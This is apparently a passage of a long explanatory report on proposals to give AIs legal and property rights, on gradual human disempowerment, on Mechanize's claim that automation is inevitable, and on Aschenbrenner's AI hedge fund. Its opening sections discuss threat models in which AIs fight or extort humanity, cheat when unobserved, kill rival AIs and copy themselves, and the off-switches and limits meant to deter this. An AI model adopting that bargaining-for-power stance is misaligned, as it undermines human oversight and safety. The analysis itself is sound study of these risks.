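The argument works only if AIs are strong enough to threaten people but not strong enough to win a war easily. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing.

Between these extremes, a stronger AI can demand better terms. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning what was left. Each side then expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI were 95% likely to win, it would expect 76% from a war and people would expect 4%, so a peaceful deal could leave people with anything from 4% to 24%.

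In a comment on Barnett's post, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes took this reasoning to its extreme, arguing that AIs could use their growing strength for extortion until the only deal they offered was a painless death for people who didn't resist. Barnett replied that AIs would create so much wealth that people could still be better off than if AI had never existed, and that he would be satisfied with a comfortable retirement. A small share of that wealth could pay for one, since 5% of an economy 100 times as large as today's would be five times what people have now. But this assumes that AIs would stop before taking everything, which Byrnes doubted.

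Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to ensure that AIs would still have much to lose from a war. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would a system that crippled advanced chip production if AIs attacked. They would also forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would give them no right to copy themselves freely. Without such limits, an AI might trade peacefully until it was sure of winning a war, and the law would have delayed the war past the point when people might have won it.

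Someone must also enforce these rules. Byrnes argued that human law works because nearly everyone wants the approval of people they respect, so most police officers and judges are honest even when nobody is watching. He compared a society of selfish AIs to one in which more than 99% of people were sociopaths. Barnett answered that people mostly avoid cheating because it fails, and that they adopted property and contract law because these worked. When cheating works, as when students use ChatGPT for homework, it spreads quickly. That example also supports Byrnes's argument, since it shows how much honest behaviour would depend on AIs never finding a way to cheat successfully.

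### Will people have anything to sell?

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on trade with people staying valuable to AIs, which they think is possible even if AIs do every job better. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI with a limited supply of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing time for something more valuable.

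However, this depends on which resource is scarce. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. If AIs were short of energy, keeping a human worker alive would use up what they wanted most, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument would then fail. Even if the argument holds, people might not earn enough from trade to live on. Barnett and his co-founders themselves expect that full automation might push wages below that level.

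In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who now runs what remains of Mechanize, imagines people living on income from land, shares and other investments, without needing jobs. He argues that AIs would leave this property alone because seizing it would make every other owner feel unsafe. He points out that the other 49 American states could change the constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

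In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi said that when the Bolsheviks seized nearly all of Russia's land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80%, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. The seizures do not explain all of this, because Russia was fighting a civil war at the time. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the country needed. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that if people no longer produced anything, AIs could take their property without losing any output.

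### Would AIs worry about being next?

Assadi replied that AIs become obsolete too. An AI that earns a living today may, like people, have only its savings once a better model replaces it, so it has a reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong rob those who no longer work. Even AIs that never became obsolete might need the labour of weaker ones, which could strike or demand higher wages if they felt threatened. Filan answered that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could deter this by threatening to blow up their own data centres.

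All this requires many AIs with different goals and abilities. But Salib and Goldstein's model treats AIs as a single player, and they say this may be realistic, because millions of copies with identical goals could act together. If so, there would be no weaker AIs to worry that they would be next after humans. Assadi accepts that his argument would not apply to a single dominant AI. He thinks one is unlikely to emerge suddenly, and gives a 5% to 10% chance of an intelligence explosion from better software alone. He also expects AIs to have trouble trusting one another, since even an AI built to enforce a treaty could have a hidden back door. Byrnes expects very capable, selfish AIs to solve that problem, because they could all gain by dividing up what people own.

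A powerful group can apparently rob outsiders without feeling less secure itself, and AIs might see people as outsiders. In the 1830s, the American government forced the Cherokees off their land, although they had made treaties with it and taken up the kind of farming it encouraged. Assadi calls this a mistake that made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. But the Cherokees still lost their land, and white Americans did not stop investing for fear of losing theirs.

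Assadi thinks the worst cases involve groups that did not share a legal system, and he expects AIs to develop within the human one. He compares people's future position to that of an ice cream seller on a beach, whose property is safe even though Amazon is far more sophisticated. But a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller. People would have no such protection from the strongest AIs unless other AIs provided it.

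### Could people lose influence without a fight?

People could also keep their property and still lose control of society, even if no AI broke the law or planned a takeover. Jan Kulveit, who criticised Bostrom's comparison to surgery, made this argument with several colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to keep it in the others.

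AIs could come to own most wealth even if everyone's property rights are respected. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AIs own 10%. People spend part of their returns, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while AIs reinvest more and theirs grows by 10%. After about 95 years, people would be roughly 100 times as rich but would own only about 10% of the total. They could easily afford food and medicine, whose prices would probably fall. But AIs could outbid them for land, which is in fixed supply, and could have far more money to spend on influencing governments.

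Giving AIs property rights could speed up this shift, because they could then accumulate wealth of their own. Without those rights, though, the same wealth would go to the owners of AI companies, and most people might lose influence anyway.

Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights. They note that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often have secure property but cannot vote. A country could treat AIs the same way, so that people kept the power to tax them and change the law. How long that power lasted would depend on whether the officials and soldiers who enforced the law were still human.

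Barnett worries less about losing influence. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) notes that discussions of AI risk often assume that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. In his earlier post, he argued that as people became less important, AIs would find it easier to harm them but would also have less reason to. He compared people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in anyone's way. Yet many hunter-gatherers have lost their land to people who simply wanted to use it. Barnett raised a similar problem himself, noting that people destroy forests without meaning to harm the animals there. He answered that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and might also upload their minds to computers to keep up with AI.

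### Is there less reason to wait?

If law and trade could protect people from unaligned AI, developers would have less reason to wait for alignment research. Barnett wrote in April 2024 that his views on AI risk made him less likely to support heavy regulation. But the new laws would also take time. Salib and Goldstein call legal change "slow and laborious" and want the rights in place before AIs become dangerous. They do not call for faster AI, and say that a ban on creating dangerous AIs until alignment improves might be wise if it were feasible. Assadi writes that it will be easier to bring AIs into the existing property system if AI advances more slowly.

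AI rights might slow AI development. If an AI owned its wages, the company that trained it would get its money back only if the AI chose to pay. Assadi counts this as an advantage, because companies would profit from aligning their AIs. Filan suspected the plan was secretly a pause. Assadi replied on AXRP that it could be seen as "a conditional pause proposal" that takes effect only if alignment is hard. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align, and wants property rights mainly as protection against later ones whose values have drifted.

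Companies have no such reason to slow down today, because they own whatever their AIs produce. If a company speeds up AI before the law changes and its AIs turn out to be unaligned, the old rules will still apply, and in Salib and Goldstein's model those rules give both people and AIs a reason to attack first.

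## If automation is inevitable, does it matter who builds it?

Someone who wants new laws in place before AI becomes dangerous might ask companies like Mechanize to hold back until then. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) replied to such requests in general by arguing that AI able to do entire jobs will come whatever anyone chooses, so "the only real choice" is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

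### The case for inevitability

The founders think that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Nobody could invent the telescope before people had learned to grind lenses, but once the prerequisites exist, several people often arrive at the same invention at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The founders see the same pattern in AI. By their estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

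They add that societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years, yet both peoples had irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. The founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

The rest of the argument is about competition. Governments have often failed to suppress a technology that gave its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop the spread of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The founders expect that a country that refused AI would fall behind. They think the same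 would happen to a country that only used AI to help workers, because a vacuum cleaner needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

### Destination, date and path

The founders write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, whatever people choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and admit that barriers can delay the water. So they think people can delay these technologies but not prevent them.

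The date a technology arrives can shift by centuries. Luke Drago gives examples in *Technocalvinism*, a rebuttal of technological determinism whose title refers to John Calvin's doctrine of predestination. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. The ancient Greeks built a geared computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. A determinist can answer that all these technologies spread in the end, but Drago objects that no evidence could refute a theory that allows for any length of delay. His examples come from a world without global trade or the internet, however, so they don't show that anyone could delay AI for centuries.

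Human cloning is a modern case of restraint. Barnett and colleagues reply that clones would take decades to give a country any real advantage, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. In a LessWrong discussion that Kulveit started, one commenter thought that a country able to copy its greatest scientists might gain an immense advantage, and noted that delaying superintelligence by even one generation could be very useful. A generation is an extremely long time by the standards of the AI debate. Barnett, who wants AI mainly for its cures, has as much reason as any safety researcher to care about a delay that long, because about 1.5 billion people would die in 25 years at the current rate.

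Nuclear power shows what makes restraint easier. The founders argue that Americans could nearly give up building reactors because coal, gas and dams did the same job at a similar cost, whereas nothing can substitute for full automation. Drago proposes a substitute, AI that makes workers more productive. He compares it to renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. (His own company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI of this kind.)

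But cost limits this strategy. If a worker earns $50 an hour and an AI tool makes her five times as productive, the work she used to do in an hour now costs $10 in wages. An AI that works alone is cheaper once it can do that work for less than $10. Drago expects the tools to keep improving because they will have many customers, which would lower the threshold. Still, as long as AI keeps getting cheaper, good tools would probably only delay full automation, unless governments taxed or banned AI that works alone.

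The founders prefer a comparison with nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and many countries built despite efforts to stop them. Another commenter on Kulveit's post replied that the world has fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War and has managed not to use them. Even if someone was always going to invent the bomb, people could still decide how many to keep and whether to drop them, and those decisions mattered a great deal.

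Even to a determinist, how automation happens can matter as much as whether it happens. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the founders by a self-described "technodeterminist", argues this using the British Empire. Britain was too small to rule distant colonies forever, so Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, but India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. *Human Agency at Stake* also grants that automation is inevitable but argues that this inevitability is not what limits human agency. *Are Technologies Inevitable*, which considers technology in general, rejects the idea that any small change in history could have led to completely different inventions, but concludes that policy can still do a lot to steer technology.

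Barnett himself thinks AI could take more than one path. In his reply to Kulveit, he wrote that it would be bad if AIs seized power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, if people gradually handed it to them through law and trade. He hopes his work helps bring about the peaceful version, which makes sense only if the path isn't already fixed.

### Why hurry the inevitable?

Drago thinks that anyone who believed an outcome was inevitable would see no need to work for it. He notes that Karl Marx called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet calling for one, and that Calvin kept preaching to people whose fate he believed God had already decided. The founders end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks AI talent is so scarce that the company needs recruits to believe they cannot change the result.

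The founders can believe automation is inevitable and still want it sooner without contradicting themselves, because they expect it to bring cures and great wealth to people alive today. Similarly, a doctor who is certain that regulators will approve a drug can still save lives by getting it approved a year early.

But if engineers can bring automation forward, as this answer assumes, governments can also delay it, and knowing that it will come eventually doesn't help in choosing between the two. The choice depends on whether earlier is better, a question the founders take up only in the short last part of their essay. *Water Above the Ocean* calls that part a "token fantasy" and argues that going faster gives society less time to plan and prepare. Barnett has defended speed at much greater length elsewhere, but there he relies on the deaths that AI could prevent and on his low estimate of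 the risk, neither of which depends on automation being inevitable. The founders' essay more directly challenges people who hope to keep human labour essential forever, because they need to prevent full automation permanently, not just delay it.

Some critics see the essay as an excuse. Drago wrote that technocalvinism appeals to people because it leaves nobody to blame for harm, and compared "the incentives made me do it" to a soldier saying he was following orders. Kulveit called the essay an example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and find clever reasons to see themselves as heroes. He guessed that people who stake their careers and fortunes on a technology will try hard not to notice that they have a choice.

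Another commenter replied that the founders had held similar views well before they started Mechanize, so the company could hardly be the reason for them. Kulveit then quoted a comment from about two years earlier in which Barnett described AIs gradually taking over the economy and government until their values drifted and people ended up powerless or extinct. Barnett had called this "very bad" and said he was not sure what to do about it. He answered that his views had changed, but less than the quotation suggested. He still thought the scenario was the most likely way for AI to go wrong, but said he should have distinguished a violent loss of human power from a voluntary one.

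The founders say that people "should be glad" about full automation, which is closer to claiming credit than to avoiding blame by pleading helplessness. But the argument that someone else would do it anyway covers only part of their responsibility, because they still choose when to act. A demolition firm is to blame if it starts before the tenants have left, even if the building would have come down whoever got the contract.

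### How far did Mechanize move the date?

The founders' examples suggest that Mechanize has not changed the date of automation much. Hall and Héroult both found the same aluminium process in 1886, so the world would have had it that year without Hall. Without von Ohain, someone else would have run a jet engine about a month later. The more certain it is that others would have done the same work, the less a company changes by doing it. If Mechanize turned out to have sped AI up by years, that would be evidence against the claim that AI's future was already determined.

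A rough estimate of how much a supplier speeds up AI is the number of months its work brings some capability forward, compared with nobody doing that work, multiplied by the chance that no rival would have done it. Suppose Mechanize's training tasks let AI master a certain kind of programming two months early, and there is a 10% chance that no rival would have made anything equivalent. The expected speedup is then 0.2 months, or about six days. With a 50% chance, it would be a month.

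This assumes a rival would have been just as quick. If the rival would have delivered half a month later, the 90% of cases with a rival add another 0.45 months, for a total of about 20 days. The speedup for full automation would probably be smaller, because it also requires more chips, capable robots and training for every other kind of job.

About a million people die every six days. If AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, bringing it forward by six days would save that many people. But hurrying would kill more people than it saved, on average, if it raised the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.012 percentage points. Small effects on the arrival date can therefore matter a great deal to both sides of the argument, and they are very hard to measure.

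### Who else would have done the work?

Mechanize had many rivals. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* lists it alongside Habitat, DeepTune, Fleet, Vmax, Turing, Preference Model, Bespoke Labs and Veris, among many others. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another rival, Plato, which started in 2025 and has raised $19 million in total. Plato pays professionals in fields including customer support, accounting and healthcare administration to rebuild their jobs as simulations. It checks both an AI agent's result and how the agent reached it, so that the agent can't score well by gaming the test. Stanciuc also reports that Patronus AI raised $50 million in June 2026 to test agents in simulated settings, and that the training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data to build similar environments.

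The customers are also potential suppliers. According to *The Future of Reinforcement Learning Environments in AI Development*, Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that all the big AI companies build environments themselves. They can also afford to attract outside suppliers. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is over a hundred times what Mechanize raised in its 2026 funding round.

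So someone would almost certainly have sold environments of some kind, but it is less clear that anyone would have made equally good ones as soon. Plato's simulated office jobs, for example, can't replace a very hard programming task. Invisible Technologies' *Why frontier labs outsource RL environments* estimates the industry's supply at a few hundred engineers and argues that the AI companies' own teams can't cover every field they need. Invisible competes for this business, so it has an interest in portraying outside help as scarce and necessary. If its estimate is right, though, Mechanize's staff of about 35 could have been around a tenth of those engineers.

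### Why headcount and price are poor measures

Even if Mechanize employed a tenth of the engineers working on automation, it would not necessarily account for a tenth of the progress. Many of its engineers would probably have done similar work for a rival or an AI company if Mechanize had never existed, so each added only the difference between what they achieved at Mechanize and what they would have achieved elsewhere. Mechanize could also account for more than a tenth of the progress, because a small team may find a better method that others copy.

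The price of a training task mostly reflects the cost of computing power. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each time, at $15 per million tokens. One round of training on the task then costs $480, and five rounds cost $2,400. If a badly made task wastes half of that, a developer should be willing to pay up to $1,200 more for a good one. This amount doesn't depend on how much sooner the training would bring about automation.

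The more than $1.5 billion that Dina reported from Google's talks with Mechanize is no better as a measure, because Google would be paying for the benefit to itself. If the deal helped Google catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding and win $2 billion of business from them, it would have been worth the money even if the world's best coding model were no better than before. Catching up seems to have been the aim, since Sina linked the deal to Google's delayed Gemini Pro model and its competition with those two companies. If Google succeeds, its rivals may hurry to stay ahead, which could still bring advanced AI sooner. Their lead would also be shorter, leaving them less time for the extra precautions that Bostrom hoped a leading company would take.

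## What happens when AGI forecasters own a stake in AI?

Mechanize's founders set out to profit from AI by selling training material to the companies that build it, while Aschenbrenner aimed to profit by predicting it better than other investors. He launched his fund around the time he published *Situational Awareness*. That same month, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described him as an AI investor and so "not a disinterested party". Two years later he ran one of the world's fastest-growing hedge funds, and he nearly lost it in July 2026.

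### From an essay to a $45 billion portfolio

A hedge fund pools money from rich people and institutions and can take risks that ordinary funds avoid, such as borrowing to buy more shares or "shorting" a company, which means borrowing its shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Aschenbrenner had never managed money before starting his. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports that Aschenbrenner raised $225 million from Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded Stripe, and from Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. All of them except John Collison also backed Mechanize the following year.

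Carl Shulman, the director of research, had some finance experience from his time at Clarium Capital, a fund run by Peter Thiel. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who put in his own money and became an adviser, told Goldman he saw Aschenbrenner and Shulman as insiders building a fund around their view of AI. Another investor asked Aschenbrenner why he hadn't started a venture capital fund, which would buy stakes in young private companies. He answered that AGI would affect the world economy so much that he could take full advantage of it only in the most easily traded markets. On Patel's podcast, he said that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

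At first he bet mainly on the things AI companies need to buy. The fund bought AI shares in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model set off a fall in their prices. It also held about $459 million of options to buy shares in the chipmaker Intel, and Intel's share price rose that summer after the American government invested in the company. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025.

By early 2026, Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reported about $5.5 billion of American holdings (Goldman 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*). The largest was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power data centres. Others were CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and several bitcoin miners, whose sites already had the electricity that AI data centres need. Son cites a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026 that the fund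 had gained more than 1,000% since it started.

### What borrowing does to a bet

Borrowing magnified those gains. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, Stanciuc (2026) puts the ratio of the fund's assets to its own capital at roughly four to one. In *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, Roytburg (2026) writes that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would make the ratio between four and five to one.

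Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares rise by 20%, to $480, the investor has $180 after repaying the loan, a gain of 80%. If they fall by 20%, to $320, the investor has $20 left, a loss of 80%, and a fall of 25% would leave nothing.

The investor may also be unable to wait for prices to recover. When the shares lose value, the lender makes a "margin call", a demand for more cash or collateral. After the 20% fall, the investor holds $320 of shares on $20 of capital, sixteen times as much. To get back to four times without new money, the investor must sell $240 of shares and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan. If the shares then return to their original price, the remaining $80 of shares become worth $100. The investor still owes $60, so only $40 of the original $100 is left, a 60% loss even though the investor correctly expected a recovery.

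### The margin calls

In June and July 2026, investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. 杨 reports in *城堡证券：Situational组合敞口已削减超80%，旗舰基金7月回报创4年最佳* that Bloom Energy and the memory chipmaker Sandisk each lost more than half their value. Aschenbrenner had also shorted software companies that he expected AI to hurt, but some of them, including Adobe, rose, so the fund lost money on both its holdings and its short positions. 李 and 杨 (2026) add in *从“AI股神”抄底的“带血筹码”，Citadel已卖掉80%！* that the fund had bought far more Sandisk and Micron shares that spring while cutting its bets against Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, which might have reduced its losses had it kept them.

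Roytburg describes how the fund's losses led to further losses. Other traders worked out what the fund owned and shorted the same companies, expecting it to have to sell. Its banks demanded more collateral, Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise the money, and his sales pushed prices down again. He compared it to a bank run. 张 reports in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* that on the night of 29 July, Aschenbrenner agreed to sell $3.5 billion of shares in Anthropic to a group of investors, then withdrew the next morning.

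Aschenbrenner sold most of his listed shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, at more than 10% below their market price, and repaid his lenders. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) explains that Citadel took only the shares the fund had bought with borrowed money. AI shares recovered soon afterwards, and within weeks Citadel had shed more than 80% of the risk it had taken on. Aschenbrenner had been forced to sell when prices were near their lowest, and he told his investors that he took "full responsibility".

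### How large was the fund?

Son puts the fund's assets at $45 billion at their peak in July, while Zuckerman and colleagues put the money under management at "well over $20 billion". The two figures are compatible if the first includes shares bought with borrowed money and the second counts only investors' own capital. But Roytburg calls the $45 billion "capital", and 李 and 杨 give a net asset figure that implies about the same amount.

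The amount left after July supports the lower figure for capital. The fund lost 67% that month and ended it with about $10 billion, so it probably started with about $30 billion of capital, if few investors added or withdrew money. A 67% loss on $45 billion would have left $15 billion. With $45 billion of assets and $30 billion of capital, the fund's overall leverage would have been about 1.5 to 1. Fourfold leverage across the whole fund is hard to believe, because the fund survived even though several of its main holdings fell by much more than 25%. The higher ratio may cover only the part of the portfolio bought with loans, or it may count short positions and options.

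The percentage returns are easier to reconcile. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports a 65% loss for July to September and an 88.5% gain for the year to the end of September. Someone who invested $100 at the start of January had about $539 at the end of June, about $180 a month later and $188.50 at the end of September, when someone who had invested $100 at the end of June had $35. The original backers cannot have owned most of the fund's capital at the peak, because $225 million that grows elevenfold becomes only about $2.5 billion.

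### A smaller fund with a bigger bet on Anthropic

Aschenbrenner returned to investing within about a week of the crisis with a $400 million bet, which Stanciuc reported on 6 August. At the end of September, the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian provider of AI computing power, along with options on Sandisk, Bloom Energy and other companies from its old portfolio. AI shares then fell again. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, but that it was unclear whether the fund still held them.

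On 19 November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* relayed a Financial Times report that Aschenbrenner was discussing a new version of the fund with banks and investors. The new version would borrow again and might raise more money in 2027. The existing fund had over $10 billion left under management, about $5 billion of it in Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares at a target valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

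Five days later, Aschenbrenner wrote his investors a letter of more than 160 pages. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, the fund had stopped borrowing and shorting, was looking for a chief risk officer and had temporarily stopped accepting new money. Aschenbrenner expected to short again and perhaps to borrow again, though less than before. He promised "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", using "existential risk" to mean the risk of losing the whole fund.

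### What the returns reveal about the forecast

The July loss is weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI. No laboratory announced that month that its models had stopped improving. Share prices fell, and the fund had too much debt to wait for them to recover. Stanciuc blames the fund's risk management rather than its view of AI. Jerry Diao, who runs a coaching firm for people on Wall Street, told Son that Aschenbrenner might be right in the long run but that in public markets "you have to be prepared for the short-term".

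That defence is slightly overstated, because Aschenbrenner was also forecasting prices. He expected shares in memory chipmakers to do better than shares in software companies, but over those weeks the chipmakers did much worse. Still, someone can be wrong about which shares will rise this summer and right about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

The gains are equally weak evidence for the forecast. A company that supplies electricity to data centres can prosper in an ordinary investment boom, even if AI models never match a good researcher. Suppose the fund's shares had an 80% chance of soaring if AGI was coming by 2027 and a 60% chance if it was decades away. Someone who initially thought the two timelines equally likely should raise their estimate of early AGI from 50% to only about 57% after seeing the shares soar. Some of the profit also came from events the essay did not predict, such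 as the American government's investment in Intel.

It makes more sense to compare the forecasts directly with events. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* does this for the predictions Aschenbrenner attached dates to, and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. His fund bet largely on computing and energy, so its success partly reflects the strongest part of his essay. That success didn't test his claim that a lead in AI would be decisive in war, or his confidence that people can solve alignment.

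His November letter contains predictions that will be easier to score. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, reports that he expects the leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He also expects about three years of progress in 2027 alone, and thinks more than 400 of the S&P 500 companies could end up with limited value. His date for superintelligence, 2028, is close to the one his 2024 essay implied, so he has not changed it to suit the fund's losses. But he made these predictions to investors who had just lost most of the wealth they held at midsummer, and he may soon ask them for more money.

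### What a stake rewards

An investor who owns AI shares gains when other people expect more from AI, because they bid up the price. Most people's opinions about AI have a negligible effect on share prices, but Aschenbrenner had an audience, and his followers searched his fund's quarterly filings for ideas. During the DeepSeek scare, according to Goldman, a large technology fund reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine".

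The timing makes the essay look less like an attempt to raise prices. An investor who wants to buy cheaply should keep quiet until after buying, but Aschenbrenner published his whole argument in June 2024, before he had most of the money to invest. The essay did help attract that money, however, and several former colleagues told Goldman they suspected he had been preparing the launch while still at OpenAI.

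His policy advice also overlaps with his investments. He wants the United States to expand its power production and data centres quickly, and his fund's largest holding in early 2026 sold power equipment to data centres. A fund that profits mainly from growth in AI will usually lose from a slowdown. If a government paused AI development and Anthropic lost 40% of its value, a $5 billion stake would shrink by $2 billion. A pause might not hurt every AI company, since a ban on training more powerful models could protect those already selling good ones from new competitors.

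If his forecast is right, he may have to decide within two years whether he still supports the six-month delay for safety that he accepted in his essay. By then, the delay could cost him and his investors billions.

Fees can add to the problem, because hedge fund managers usually keep a share of their investors' gains, often 20%, but do not repay a share of the losses. If a fund has fourfold leverage and the shares it holds are equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, an investor with $100 gains or loses $80. The manager earns $16 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of $8, while the investor averages nothing before fees. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner kept almost all of his own wealth in the fund, so he had a strong reason not to gamble this way. He took the risk anyway, which suggests overconfidence more than cynicism.

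A stake also rewards accuracy, which is the main argument for letting forecasters bet. A commentator can be wrong for years without losing anything, whereas an investor who misjudges the demand for chips loses money and has to find out why. But a fund manager can have excellent financial reasons to forecast AI revenue well without having any to forecast the risk of catastrophe well. Two investors who agree about how fast AI companies will grow may well buy the same shares even if one puts the risk of human extinction at 1% and the other at 30%, because no investment pays out after extinction.

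### "Sold out" or sincere?

Some people in AI safety saw Aschenbrenner's fund as a betrayal. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that people worried about extinction "basically think he sold out". Another former OpenAI researcher thought he had either stopped believing the risk was serious or was "arguably being disingenuous". Aschenbrenner declined to comment for the article.

Another possibility is that Aschenbrenner thinks AI is dangerous, that it will come soon whatever he does, and that he can make money and gain influence in the meantime. His friend Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher who also backed Mechanize, gave Goldman roughly this defence. Douglas called the fund a "theory of change", a plan for having an effect on the world, because it gives Aschenbrenner a credible voice in finance, and said Aschenbrenner was backing his views with money.

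Aschenbrenner's bet is good evidence that he expects AI to grow quickly, because few people would put nearly everything they own into a forecast they thought was false. It does little to show that he reached the forecast without bias, since people can sincerely believe what is profitable for them to believe. It also doesn't show how much he worries about safety, because someone who expected AI to end in disaster could make the same investments while the boom lasted.

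Chana Messinger, a member of the effective altruism community, wrote soon after the launch that the fund made her nervous. Aschenbrenner and his investors would gain from faster progress towards AGI, so they might be tempted to favour it at the expense of safety. She also thought that backers such as Patrick Collison seemed more interested in economic and technological progress than in the risks of AI, so they were unlikely to press Aschenbrenner to slow down. And she feared that the enterprise would encourage a race while cooperation with China was still possible.

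Messinger thought the essay's influence on governments would probably matter more than the fund. She also thought the fund could do good by giving AI safety another source of money or by helping Aschenbrenner understand the industry. She gave him credit for refusing to sign an agreement when he left OpenAI, even though refusing cost him equity in the company.

Others object that the fund itself speeds up AI. A former strategist in effective altruism told Goldman that a fund of its size is "meaningfully providing capital". Even if a large fund buys listed shares from other shareholders, it can push up the share price, which lets the company raise money more cheaply. The objection is stronger when a fund buys new shares from a private company, which can spend the money on chips. When the fund had to sell in July, it had the opposite effect, making it slightly harder for the same companies to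 raise money, at least for a few days.

### Investing as a hedge for safety donors

AI safety donors have another reason to own AI shares. They need the most money if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI companies are likely to be worth the most. Effective altruists call investing for this reason "mission hedging", because it works as insurance for the donor's mission.

Suppose a donor with $100 million thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An ordinary fund would turn the money into $150 million either way. AI shares would turn it into $250 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow, which is the same on average. But if each million dollars spent on safety does one unit of good when progress is slow and two when it is fast, the ordinary fund would pay for 225 units on average and the AI shares 275, over a fifth more.

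The advantage disappears if extra money soon stops being useful. If progress were so fast that safety groups could no longer hire and train enough people, the second $100 million might achieve very little. A donor who holds the shares until superintelligence arrives will also get the money too late to help prevent a disaster, so the plan needs a date or a price at which to sell.

Another weakness of mission hedging is that AI shares can fall even while AI is advancing quickly, as they did in July 2026. A donor with fourfold leverage could have lost everything just when the money was most useful, whereas one who did not borrow could have waited for the recovery. Mission hedging therefore supports owning some AI shares, but not in the way Aschenbrenner's fund owned them. The argument also works only for people who will spend the gains on safety, and most of the fund's gains belong to its investors,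 who can spend them on anything.

Some of the largest donors to AI safety already have a hedge of this kind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, each 1% of Anthropic is worth $14 billion, more than three times the roughly $4 billion that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given to all causes by late 2025.

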